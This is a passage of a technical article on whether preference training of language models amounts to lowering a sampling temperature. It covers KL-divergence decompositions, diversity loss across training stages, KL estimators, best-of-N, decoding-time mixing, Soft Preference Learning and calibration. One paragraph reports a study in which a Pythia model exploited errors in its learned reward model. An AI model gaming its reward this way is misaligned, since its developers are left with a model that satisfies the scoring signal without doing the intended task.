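No other exponent brings $p_\gamma$ closer to $\pi$. The divergence between them is $-H(\pi)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]+\log Z_\gamma$, and its derivative with respect to $\gamma$ is $\mathbb{E}_{p_\gamma}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]$. The derivative rises with $\gamma$, so the divergence is smallest where the two averages agree. At that point it reduces to a difference of entropies:

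$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma)=H(p_\gamma)-H(\pi).$$

Csiszar's version of Pythagoras' theorem then splits the total change into a part that a temperature explains and a part that it doesn't:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\gamma\,\|\,p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\gamma).$$

The table applies this to two optima of the running example at $\beta=1$. The reward of $\ln 4$ goes to A, the most probable response, in one and to D in the other.

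| Rewarded response | Fitted temperature | KL from reference (nats) | Explained by temperature | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.021 |
| D | 3.1 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.105 |

A lower temperature explains 89% of the change when A earns the reward. When D earns it, the best-fitting temperature is much higher and explains only 44%. For a very small tilt, the explained share is $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between reward and base log-probability.

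Matching entropies instead of log-probabilities can give a very different temperature. The optimum that favours D has the same entropy as the reference model at a temperature of 1.2, but this is weak evidence of a good fit, because distributions with equal entropy can rank responses in opposite orders.

A fit over many prompts can use one exponent for all prompts or a separate exponent for each. With a single exponent, the formula for the leftover divergence still holds on average over prompts. If separate exponents fit much better, no single temperature describes the training.

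Response length can distort the fitted temperature. Suppose the base model writes 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 nat each, and the trained model writes 400 tokens averaging −0.6. The average total log-probability falls from −200 to −240, so the fitted temperature is above 1, even though the tokens have become easier to predict on average. Fitting separately for responses of similar length would reduce this problem.

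### Why the fit is hard to compute

Samples from the trained model give its entropy, its average $\ell$ and its KL divergence from $p$. The average log-probability and the entropy of $p_\gamma$ are harder to compute, because they require samples from the tempered model or an estimate of $Z_\gamma$.

One shortcut for approximating the distribution proportional to $p(y)^\gamma$ is to draw responses from $p$ and weight each by $p(y)^{\gamma-1}$. If log-probabilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 nats, this works for $\gamma=1.05$, where 100 weighted draws are about as informative as 37 direct draws from the target. Matching one direct draw takes about 55 weighted draws at $\gamma=1.1$ and about 9 million at $\gamma=1.2$.

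Karan and Du's sampler, which repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft, avoids these weights, but it produces the right distribution only if it runs long enough. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) report in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that samplers of this kind do not converge with realistic amounts of computation, so a fit based on them would compare the trained model with something other than $p_\gamma$. They also report that picking the best of several ordinary samples reproduced most of the samplers' gains on reasoning tasks, and that the gains became inconsistent across models and tasks when they fine-tuned a model to match the tempered distribution more closely. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with a faster token-by-token approximation, but a fit would need evidence that its samples have the right average log-probability,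 which good test scores don't provide.

Training a model to match $p_\gamma$ also has problems. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* trained 3-billion-parameter models with the base model's log-probability as the reward and found training highly unstable. That experiment had no KL penalty, so its target was the single most probable response, not a tempered distribution.

For small changes, there is an approximation that avoids sampling $p_\gamma$. If $\Delta=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_p[\ell]$, then

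$$\gamma\approx1+\frac{\Delta}{\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\gamma\,\|\,p)\approx\frac{\Delta^2}{2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\ell)}.$$

Both are exact if $\ell$ is normally distributed. For the two optima in the table, the approximate exponents are 1.94 and 0.28, compared with exact values of 2.24 and 0.32.

### The closest published fits

No published study appears to have fitted a whole-response temperature to an aligned model in this way. Several have matched something simpler.

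*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested an RLHF model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it gives its answers match how often they are right. The model was badly overconfident, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on several tasks. The paper also mentions an earlier gender-bias test in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model at a lower temperature. If we take the calibration correction at face value, RLHF affected the answers in the calibration tests like a temperature of 0.4. But the corrected model could be well calibrated without matching the model before RLHF. Questions with a few fixed answers are also a weak test, because with two options, as we saw, nearly any reward looks like a temperature change.

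*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) adjusted the temperature of a reasoning model to match its entropy to that of the base model. On a set of competition maths problems, a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22 at a temperature of 0.6. Raising the temperature to 0.9 brought its entropy to 0.47, about that of the base model at 0.6. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) used a similar match to compare methods of supervised fine-tuning. Temperatures of 0.93 and 0.91 gave two fine-tuned models the same average entropy as a third over about 281,000 token positions. Both studies matched entropies to make a comparison fair, and neither tested whether the matched distributions were alike.

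Another approach is to temper the base model at a chosen exponent and compare its performance with the trained model's. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used Karan and Du's sampler at $\gamma=4$. The sampler raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On the harder AIME problems, it scored 16.7% and 20.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, below the 20.0% and 23.3% from always taking the most likely token. Across two models and two years of AIME problems, reinforcement learning beat the sampler by about 5 to 14 percentage points. These results count against the idea that training only sharpens the base model, but they cover only one exponent, and the sampler may not have reached its target distribution.

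### Where diversity falls during training

Such a fit isolates the reward tilt only if $p$ is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one, because narrowing during supervised fine-tuning is not part of the tilt.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured diversity at each stage for Olmo 3, a model family whose developers release intermediate checkpoints. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks. Their main measure is the average distance between pairs of vectors that represent the responses' meanings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

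| Olmo 3 version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93 |

Think learned from worked-out reasoning by two other models, and Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The formula for the tilted optimum applies most directly to DPO because the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points Instruct lost, and for very few of the points Think lost.

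Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the training data. The comparison supports this only loosely, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint. Instruct's fine-tuning therefore restored some of the diversity that Think had lost, and DPO then reduced it again. RL-Zero had high diversity but much lower accuracy. Its versions scored between 50% and 61% on grade-school maths, compared with 93% for Think.

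Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, between 57% and 64% of the loss remained on maths tasks, 83% on a test of following instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. In short stories, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A fit based on the entropy of texts could easily miss a loss of ideas like this.

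#### More fine-tuning, less variety?

Supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of responses should make a model's outputs narrow too. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that models wrote stories less varied in meaning after fine-tuning on more examples, and that models that fit the fine-tuning data more closely were less diverse. They also found that larger pretrained Qwen and Llama models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but that this trend was reversed in the released instruction-tuned versions. They attribute the reversal to supervised fine-tuning as well, although released instruction-tuned models have usually had preference training too.

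Fine-tuning can also restore variety if the data are varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four models on answers from three large social surveys. It compared how often two random answers from a model agree with how often two real respondents' answers agree. Before training, the median ratio of these rates was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the models, and with enough data it came close to 1 for all four. On coding problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups towards the human level. Both sets of results fit the view that supervised fine-tuning moves a model's diversity towards that of its data.

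#### Predictability under an outside model

Nik Khah and Bahreini's study of models as judges also tested the same models as writers. Each checkpoint of OLMo-2 and Zephyr wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the pretrained model from the other family scored them. The first two columns give the surprise, the average negative log-probability per token. The last column gives the story's surprise under its own family's final model minus its surprise under that family's pretrained model.

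| Stage that wrote the stories | Outside surprise, OLMo-2 | Outside surprise, Zephyr | Final minus pretrained, OLMo-2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.915 nats | 2.105 nats | +0.434 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −9.2% | −24.9% | −0.121 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% | −0.567 |
| Further reinforcement learning | −7.7% | no such stage | −0.581 |

Almost all the drop in surprise, as measured by the outside model, came at supervised fine-tuning. DPO then changed OLMo-2's stories a great deal, as the last column shows, but didn't make them more predictable to the outside model. Lowering the fine-tuned model's temperature probably would have, so DPO's effect looks more like a tilt towards particular kinds of text. Scoring the DPO stories with the fine-tuned model would test this more directly.

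These figures also allow a very rough temperature fit. For stories by the final model, the last column is minus the log-ratio $\log(\pi/p)$ per token, so its average estimates the KL divergence from the pretrained model. The estimate is about 0.58 nats per token for OLMo-2 and 0.33 for Zephyr, or 116 and 65 nats over 200 tokens. The true values may differ because Nik Khah and Bahreini excluded the least likely tokens when sampling. If log-probabilities under each family's own pretrained model rose as much as they did under the outside one, the average total log-probability rose by about 30 nats for OLMo-2 and 101 for Zephyr.

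With a standard deviation of 20 nats, the bell-curve approximation gives exponents of 1.07 for OLMo-2 and 1.25 for Zephyr. A temperature change would then explain about 1% of the total divergence for OLMo-2 and 20% for Zephyr. The compared stories typically differed by 0.3 to 0.45 nats per token, which suggests a larger standard deviation and even smaller shares. These estimates cover every stage after pretraining and depend on a stand-in for the right scoring model, so they suggest but don't establish that a proper fit would leave much of the change unexplained.

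### The branching factor

*LLM Probability Concentration*, by Yang, Li and Holtzman, measures narrowing with the branching factor, which is the effective number of choices a model has at each token. For responses of length $N$, it is

$$B=\exp\!\left(\frac{H(\pi)}{N}\right).$$

Halving the factor removes 0.69 nats of entropy per token.

Yang, Li and Holtzman estimate the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 50 responses per prompt. For short responses, they compute the entropy at every step and average it. For long ones, they use the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less computation and approaches the average entropy as the response gets longer. They sample only from the most likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, so the figures leave out rare choices.

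Aligned Llama models had branching factors two to five times smaller than their base versions. The difference was often largest in the first few tokens, where in one case the factor was 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. The factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When the researchers replaced the start of a response with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again. A low value late in a response is therefore partly due to the model conditioning on its own text.

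The training stage that narrowed the model most varied by model family and size. On a story-writing task, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42%, and DPO cut it by 21%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the cuts were 15% and 26%. In checkpoints from the RLHFlow project, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and standard RLHF each reduced it further to 2.17. These reductions correspond to entropy drops of 0.54 nats per token from supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 from preference training.

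#### Low-entropy continuations in the base model

Yang, Li and Holtzman propose that alignment mostly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", after which the base model's continuations are already predictable. To test this, they let the base version of Llama-3-70B write responses, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, a small aligned model supplied one word. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor dropped. Because the substitutions were made only where the base model was uncertain, the method itself may have caused part of the drop.

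If the proposal is right, the effect would resemble lowering the whole-response temperature, not the token-level one. Suppose a base model starts 1% of its responses with "Sure", followed by one of $e^{20}$ equally likely continuations. Any other opening is followed by one of $e^{100}$ equally likely continuations. Each response that begins with "Sure" is then far more probable than each of the others. Lowering the whole-response temperature to 0.91 therefore raises the probability of "Sure" from 1% to 95%, while lowering the token-level temperature to 0.91 reduces it to 0.6%.

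A reward could produce the same shift if raters liked responses that begin with "Sure", even if their ratings didn't depend on how probable a response was. But if raters prefer an opening that leads to more varied text, a reward tilt would favour that opening, while a lower whole-response temperature would tend to avoid it.

### Why training may miss the optimum

Real training works with limited data, stops after a limited number of steps, and sometimes optimizes a slightly different objective.

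At the optimum, $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/p(y))$ is equal for all responses to a prompt, which can be checked with the same samples used to estimate the KL divergence. If this quantity varies a lot among a model's samples, the model is not at the optimum for that reward. A constant value is weaker evidence that the model is at the optimum, because responses it has stopped producing don't appear in the sample.

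#### Limited preference data

Yang and colleagues separate three sources of error in DPO: a model that can't represent the target, a finite number of preference labels, and an optimizer that stops before reaching the optimum. Having finitely many labels can make a policy too extreme. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one of two responses, but the dataset contains only one judgement, in that response's favour. A flexible enough model fits that label best by making the implicit reward gap as large as possible, although the true gap is $\ln 4$. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards grew without limit, sometimes leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability.

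How far the gap grows depends on when training stops. The DPO update for a pair includes the factor

$$\sigma\!\left(-\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\right]\right),$$

where $y_1$ is the preferred response. At $\beta=0.1$, the factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 once the log-odds have moved by 50 nats. Yang and colleagues argue that the factor is small when the reference model strongly favours the wrong response. This can't be true at the beginning, when the policy equals the reference and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. But correcting a large initial error takes a large move, and the updates weaken along the way.

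#### Stopping early and weak penalties

Under the idealized training algorithm discussed earlier, stopping early without a penalty gives the exact optimum for some larger $\beta$. Ordinary training doesn't follow that path exactly, so an early checkpoint may not be the optimum of the intended reward at any $\beta$.

Cui and colleagues' covariance account describes what happens to entropy along the way. If we add the KL penalty to the same idealized algorithm, entropy changes at the rate

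$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\mathrm{Cov}_\pi\!\left(\log\pi,\;r-\beta\log\frac{\pi}{p}\right).$$

Entropy falls while the model's more probable responses tend to have higher penalized rewards, that is, while the covariance between log-probability and penalized reward is positive. At the optimum, all responses have the same penalized reward, so the covariance is zero and entropy stops changing. Without a KL penalty, nothing keeps entropy at an intermediate value. The runs in which Cui and colleagues saw entropy fall towards zero had no such penalty, so the final entropy depended on when training stopped. In such runs, the split of probability among responses with equal rewards also depends on the path training takes.

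Reinforcement learning without the penalty doesn't always cause a large loss of diversity, as Olmo 3 shows. It slightly increased the variety of meaning in Think's outputs, after fine-tuning had already removed most of that variety. In Instruct, the same kind of training removed 37% of the base model's diversity on grade-school maths in a single stage.

#### Biased estimates of the KL penalty

Even when the stated objective includes a KL penalty, the training code may optimize a different objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compares two common estimates of the KL divergence. K1 is the log-ratio $\log(\pi/p)$ for each sampled token. K3 is $p/\pi-1-\log(p/\pi)$, which has the same average and usually varies less. Training code can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

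Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. If K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise and nothing else. GRPO puts K3 in the loss. For a response of one token, the average gradient of that penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[-\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=-\sum_y p(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the reversed KL divergence, with the reference model first, so for one-token answers the reversed penalty determines the predicted optimum. In the earlier 80/20 example at $\beta=0.1$, the less popular answer would have a probability of 3.5% instead of one in a million. For longer responses, the penalty works this way at each token but leaves out how earlier tokens affect later ones, so neither formula is exact.

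Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with these variants. K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of $\beta$, and K3 in the reward made it collapse. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable, but K1 in the reward gave higher scores on both maths and science questions outside the training data. These experiments measured accuracy, so the effect on diversity remains a prediction from the formula.

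### Approximating the tilt by sampling

A reward can reshape a model's output without any training. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws $N$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. If no two responses have the same reward, its distribution is

$$\pi_N(y)\approx p(y)\,N\,F(y)^{N-1},$$

where $F(y)$ is the share of the reference model's responses that score lower than $y$. Best-of-N is therefore a tilt by $(N-1)\log F(y)$ at $\beta=1$. Only the ranking of the rewards matters. With $N=16$, the probability of a response at the 99th percentile grows about four times as much as that of one at the 90th, whether their rewards differ by 0.1 or by 10. Exponential tilting would treat those two cases very differently.

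The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is about $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats for $N=16$ and 8.0 for $N=8{,}192$. It grows so slowly that reaching 20 nats would require more than a billion responses. At the divergences it can practically reach, however, best-of-N gets nearly as much reward as exponential tilting does for the same divergence. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 8,192 responses scores about 3.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 4.0 for exponential tilting.

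As the number of draws grows, best-of-N returns the highest-reward response more often, while soft best-of-N approaches the exact tilt for a chosen $\beta$. In the running example, where D has a reward of $\ln 4$, best-of-N returns D 41% of the time with four draws and 74% with ten, compared with 36% at the exact optimum for $\beta=1$. Wang and colleagues also describe best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of responses and comes close to the exact tilt if rewards are uniformly distributed.

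Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, applied the tilt to unusually large samples. For each of 128 prompts, they drew 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and weighted each one by the exponential of its reward. They took the rewards from small models trained on up to 300,000 comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard, and compared tilting with best-of-N.

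With both methods, the best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the mathematical model behind this result, $M$ comparisons support at most about $\log(2M)$ nats of useful divergence, or 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons. Doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. Training that moves further from the reference can still raise the learned reward, but in this model it can't raise the limit on the true reward.

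A weighted sample of this kind can't represent a strong tilt. Even if one response gets all the weight, the divergence from equal weights is only $\log 8{,}192$, or 9.0 nats. Rare responses with very high rewards may also be missing from the sample. But for mild tilts, such a sample comes close to the predicted optimum without optimization error.

Aouad and colleagues used it to study reward, not diversity. Also recording each response's log-probability under the reference model would be enough to estimate $b$, $\rho$ and the entropy of the optimum. Comparing the optimum with a model trained from the same reference on the same reward, with a similar KL divergence, could then show how much of the model's lost diversity the optimum predicts and how much came from the training process.

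## What raising the temperature after training can undo

If training only lowers the temperature, raising it afterwards should restore the model that training started from. Raising the whole-response temperature of the tilted optimum to $T$ gives

$$\pi_T(y)\propto p(y)^{1/T}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta T}\right).$$

If the reward is $b\log p$, sampling the trained model at temperature $T$ gives $p$ an exponent of $(1+b/\beta)/T$, so $T=1+b/\beta$ restores the reference model exactly. With $b=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, that gives $T=1.5$. Exact recovery is possible only for rewards that are linear in log-probability, because only they act as a temperature change. For any other reward, raising the temperature weakens the reward's effect but also flattens the reference distribution.

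If we split the reward into its log-probability part and the remainder $e$, the temperature $1+b/\beta$ still cancels the first part and leaves

$$\pi_T(y)\propto p(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{e(y)}{\beta+b}\right).$$

The remainder acts as it would under a slightly larger KL weight. The rough estimate of $b$ from human ratings was 0.003 per nat for 200-token responses. At $\beta=0.1$, a temperature of 1.03 cancels this slope and leaves the remainder at 97% of its strength.

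### Weakening the reward alone

To undo some of the training without flattening anything, we can multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log(\pi/p)$ plus a constant, we don't need to know the reward to do this:

$$p(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda\, r(y)}{\beta}\right)\propto p(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right)^{\lambda}=p(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi(y)^{\lambda}.$$

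The result is a geometric mixture, formed by taking a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities and normalizing. It is also the optimum for a KL weight of $\beta/\lambda$, so $\lambda=0.5$ has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. If $\lambda=1/T$, the mixture and the higher temperature weaken the reward equally and differ only in the exponent on $p$, which is 1 for the mixture and $1/T$ for the higher temperature.

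The running example, where the rare response D earns $\ln4$ and $\beta=1$, shows how much this matters.

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.213 | 0 |
| Trained optimum | 0.364 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.364 | 1.264 | 0.186 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.312 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 1.350 | 0.145 |
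| Temperature 4 | 0.282 | 0.237 | 0.199 | 0.282 | 1.377 | 0.148 |
| Mixture, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.111 | 0.222 | 1.273 | 0.036 |
| Mixture, $\lambda=0.25$ | 0.475 | 0.238 | 0.119 | 0.168 | 1.248 | 0.008 |

Training made A and D equally probable, and they stay equal at every temperature. The lowest divergence from the reference model at any temperature is 0.143 nats, at $T=2.4$, which is still 77% of the original divergence. The mixture keeps A, B and C in their original 4:2:1 ratio and approaches the reference model as $\lambda$ falls. If the reward had gone to A, the most probable response, a temperature of 2 would have reduced the divergence from 0.193 to 0.010 nats.

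Raising the temperature after training restores the entropy much more easily than it restores the original distribution. The earlier bell-curve example shows this at $\beta=0.25$, with a slope of 0.02 and standard deviations of 10 nats for log-probability and 1 for the remainder. A temperature of 1.15 returns the entropy to its starting value but reduces the divergence from the reference model only from 8.3 to 6.2 nats, and no temperature brings the divergence below 6.0 nats.

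The two operations can also differ in their effect on the average reward. Weakening the tilt always lowers it, but raising the temperature can raise it, as happened in Tan and colleagues' samples from an aligned Llama 2 model.

### Mixing two models while generating

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proved the mixture formula and turned it into a sampling method. Sampling from the exact mixture is impractical, so the method mixes the two models' next-token distributions instead. It adds $\lambda$ times the trained model's logits (the scores a model converts to token probabilities) to $1-\lambda$ times the reference model's, and samples the next token from the resulting distribution.

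This approximation has the same flaw as token-level temperature, though the error can be small. Suppose again that A and B share a first token and C and D share another. At $\lambda=0.5$, the token-level mixture gives D a probability of 0.230, compared with 0.222 for the exact mixture. The same formula can also strengthen a reward, but the error is larger. At $\lambda=2$, it gives D a probability of 0.636 instead of 0.696.

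Liu and colleagues compared the method with models retrained at each penalty. In a toy task that rewarded a small T5 model for summaries with a length between 40 and 50, the mixtures and the retrained models produced similar spreads of lengths. In a second task, a larger T5 model summarized Reddit posts with $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 10. Another language model judged 1,000 summaries from each version, and the mixtures and the retrained models performed about equally well. But large values of $\lambda$ could ruin the text. A chat model that warned against making a fake credit card when $\lambda=1$ ran words together in its warning when $\lambda=10$.

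These experiments support the claim that the mixture imitates training with a different penalty. They measured reward, length and win rates, so they don't show how much variety a smaller $\lambda$ brings back. The mixture can't undo training that the reference model has already had. If the reference model is the supervised fine-tuned model, variety lost in supervised fine-tuning stays lost. Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained model can be used instead, so that the mixture weakens the effects of both stages of training.

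The method needs the token probabilities of both models and roughly doubles the time and memory for generation. Changing the temperature requires neither a second model nor the extra time and memory. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) removes this overhead by training a single model to match the mixture's next-token distributions. Since $\lambda$ can be set freely, the same pair of models can produce training targets of many strengths.

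### Building a higher temperature into training

Slocum and colleagues call their method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). It is the objective described earlier with separate weights, $\eta$ on the policy's entropy and $\beta$ on the reference model's log-probability. Solving its optimum for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\eta\log\pi(y)-\beta\log p(y)+\text{constant}.$$

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model yields a loss that trains directly on preference pairs, with DPO's loss as the special case $\eta=\beta$. If raters are evenly split between two responses, DPO's loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference odds, while SPL's loss with $\eta=2\beta$ is lowest when the model takes the square root of those odds, so a ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1.

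The SPL optimum is the DPO optimum at a whole-response temperature of $\eta/\beta$, so in the running example $\eta=2$ and $\beta=1$ give the row for temperature 2. SPL can't restore the reference model either, unless the reward is linear in log-probability. Raising $\eta$ and $\beta$ together would weaken only the reward tilt, but that is ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$.

#### Comparison with token-level temperature

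Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the HH-RLHF preference data for 5,000 steps at $\beta=0.1$. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and compared SPL, at whole-response temperatures from 1 to 11, with DPO, at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures, and SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO in all nine pairings. In six of the nine, SPL beat every sampling method they tried, including min-p, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one.

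Two of the diversity measures used ratings by GPT-4o mini, and on one of them responses scored as less diverse at the highest temperatures, where the text was breaking down. One of the quality measures, log-probability under the reference model, is also part of the training objective.

A second experiment is easier to interpret because its problems have right answers. Slocum and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a larger preference dataset, then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from the harder MATH set. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution.

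| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard | GSM8K, medium | MATH, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8 | 28.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| SPL, whole-response temperature 1.1 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| SPL, whole-response temperature 1.2 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 74.4 | 67.0 |

More variety helped on hard problems and hurt on medium ones. But with a single attempt, plain DPO did best even on the hard problems, scoring 1.4% on GSM8K. SPL gave 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. On hard problems, SPL beat the best token-level temperature by only 4 points on GSM8K and 1 on MATH, which could be noise with at most 200 problems per group. With min-p sampling added to both methods, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL on the hard MATH problems.

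DPO and SPL differ most clearly in how their text breaks down. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories turn into fragments of code and non-words. SPL's stories at a whole-response temperature of 2 still consist of sentences, though one of the two printed examples mentions someone named Brenden whose connection to the other characters can't be worked out.

#### Why the SPL models stay readable

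A rough calculation shows why a token-level temperature of 1.4 does so much damage. Suppose that at every step a model gives one sensible token nearly all the probability and spreads the remaining 1 in 100,000 evenly over 50,000 nonsensical tokens. At a temperature of 1, about 0.2% of 200-token responses contain a nonsensical token. At 1.4, the nonsensical tokens have a combined probability of 0.6% at each step, and 69% of responses contain at least one.

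In this example, whole-response temperature has exactly the same effect, because the rescaling factor is equal at every step. At a temperature of 11, nearly every token would be nonsense. Slocum and colleagues report that SPL never produced mostly nonsensical text, even at its highest temperatures, which suggests that their trained models were well short of the formula's optimum. A likely reason is that the loss only compares responses in the preference data. It moves the odds between those responses towards even, but it does not train the model to give more probability to strings of random tokens.

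Training on the model's own samples lacks this protection. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found this in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* when they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which makes the optimum proportional to $e^{r/\eta}$, with no reference model in it. They used reinforcement learning with a learned reward to train Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At the learning rate that worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model exploited errors in the reward model whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, its summaries beat the human-written references about half the time, compared with 30–35% before training, but it did equally well without the bonus.

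None of the larger models trained this way improved on their starting point, even at a twentieth of the learning rate that worked with a KL penalty. Entropy rose in the failed runs, so the bonus was rewarding the drift it should have prevented. Unlike this method, SPL keeps the reference term and trains on fixed data, but no experiment here tests the two protections separately. An SPL model trained on its own samples at a high temperature could well behave like the Pythia models.

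### Multiple-choice answers

The best evidence for the temperature account comes from multiple-choice questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected an RLHF model's overconfidence on three evaluations. The paper calls this a quick experiment and warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature could correct.

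Newer models need similar or larger corrections. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found a best temperature of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option questions about latitude. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, found best temperatures ranging from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. A single temperature per model reduced calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

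Temperatures of this size are consistent with typicality bias, since the HelpSteer estimate implied an exponent of 6.7 for a one-token answer at $\beta=0.1$. But a model can be well calibrated without having its original distribution. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, whichever questions it gets right. Slocum and colleagues' SPL models became better calibrated than the model they started from, so their higher training temperature did more than reverse the effect of preference training.

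#### Matching the base model's answers

A stricter test fits the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of to the right answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* to avoid needing labelled data. When they used every question, those on which the base and trained models chose different answers made the fitted temperature too high, which left the trained model underconfident. They therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where the models agreed. On the MMLU exam questions, this cut Gemma 3 12B's calibration error from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted to labelled answers.

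The method works well for calibration, but it discards the questions where post-training changed the model's most probable answer, which a change in temperature cannot do. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often post-training changes that answer. For the median model, the top answer differed from the pretrained model's on 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on 46.7% in MathQA, a set of maths problems. Some of these changes may be near-ties that a small push could reverse, and the comparison includes supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training. Even so, these shares are large, since both would be zero if post-training only changed the temperature.

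The earlier method also reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on MedMCQA from 21.2% to 7.0%, using a temperature that made GPT-4o as confident as the pretrained version of Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o was not trained from Gemma, so matching Gemma's confidence does not restore the distribution from before training.

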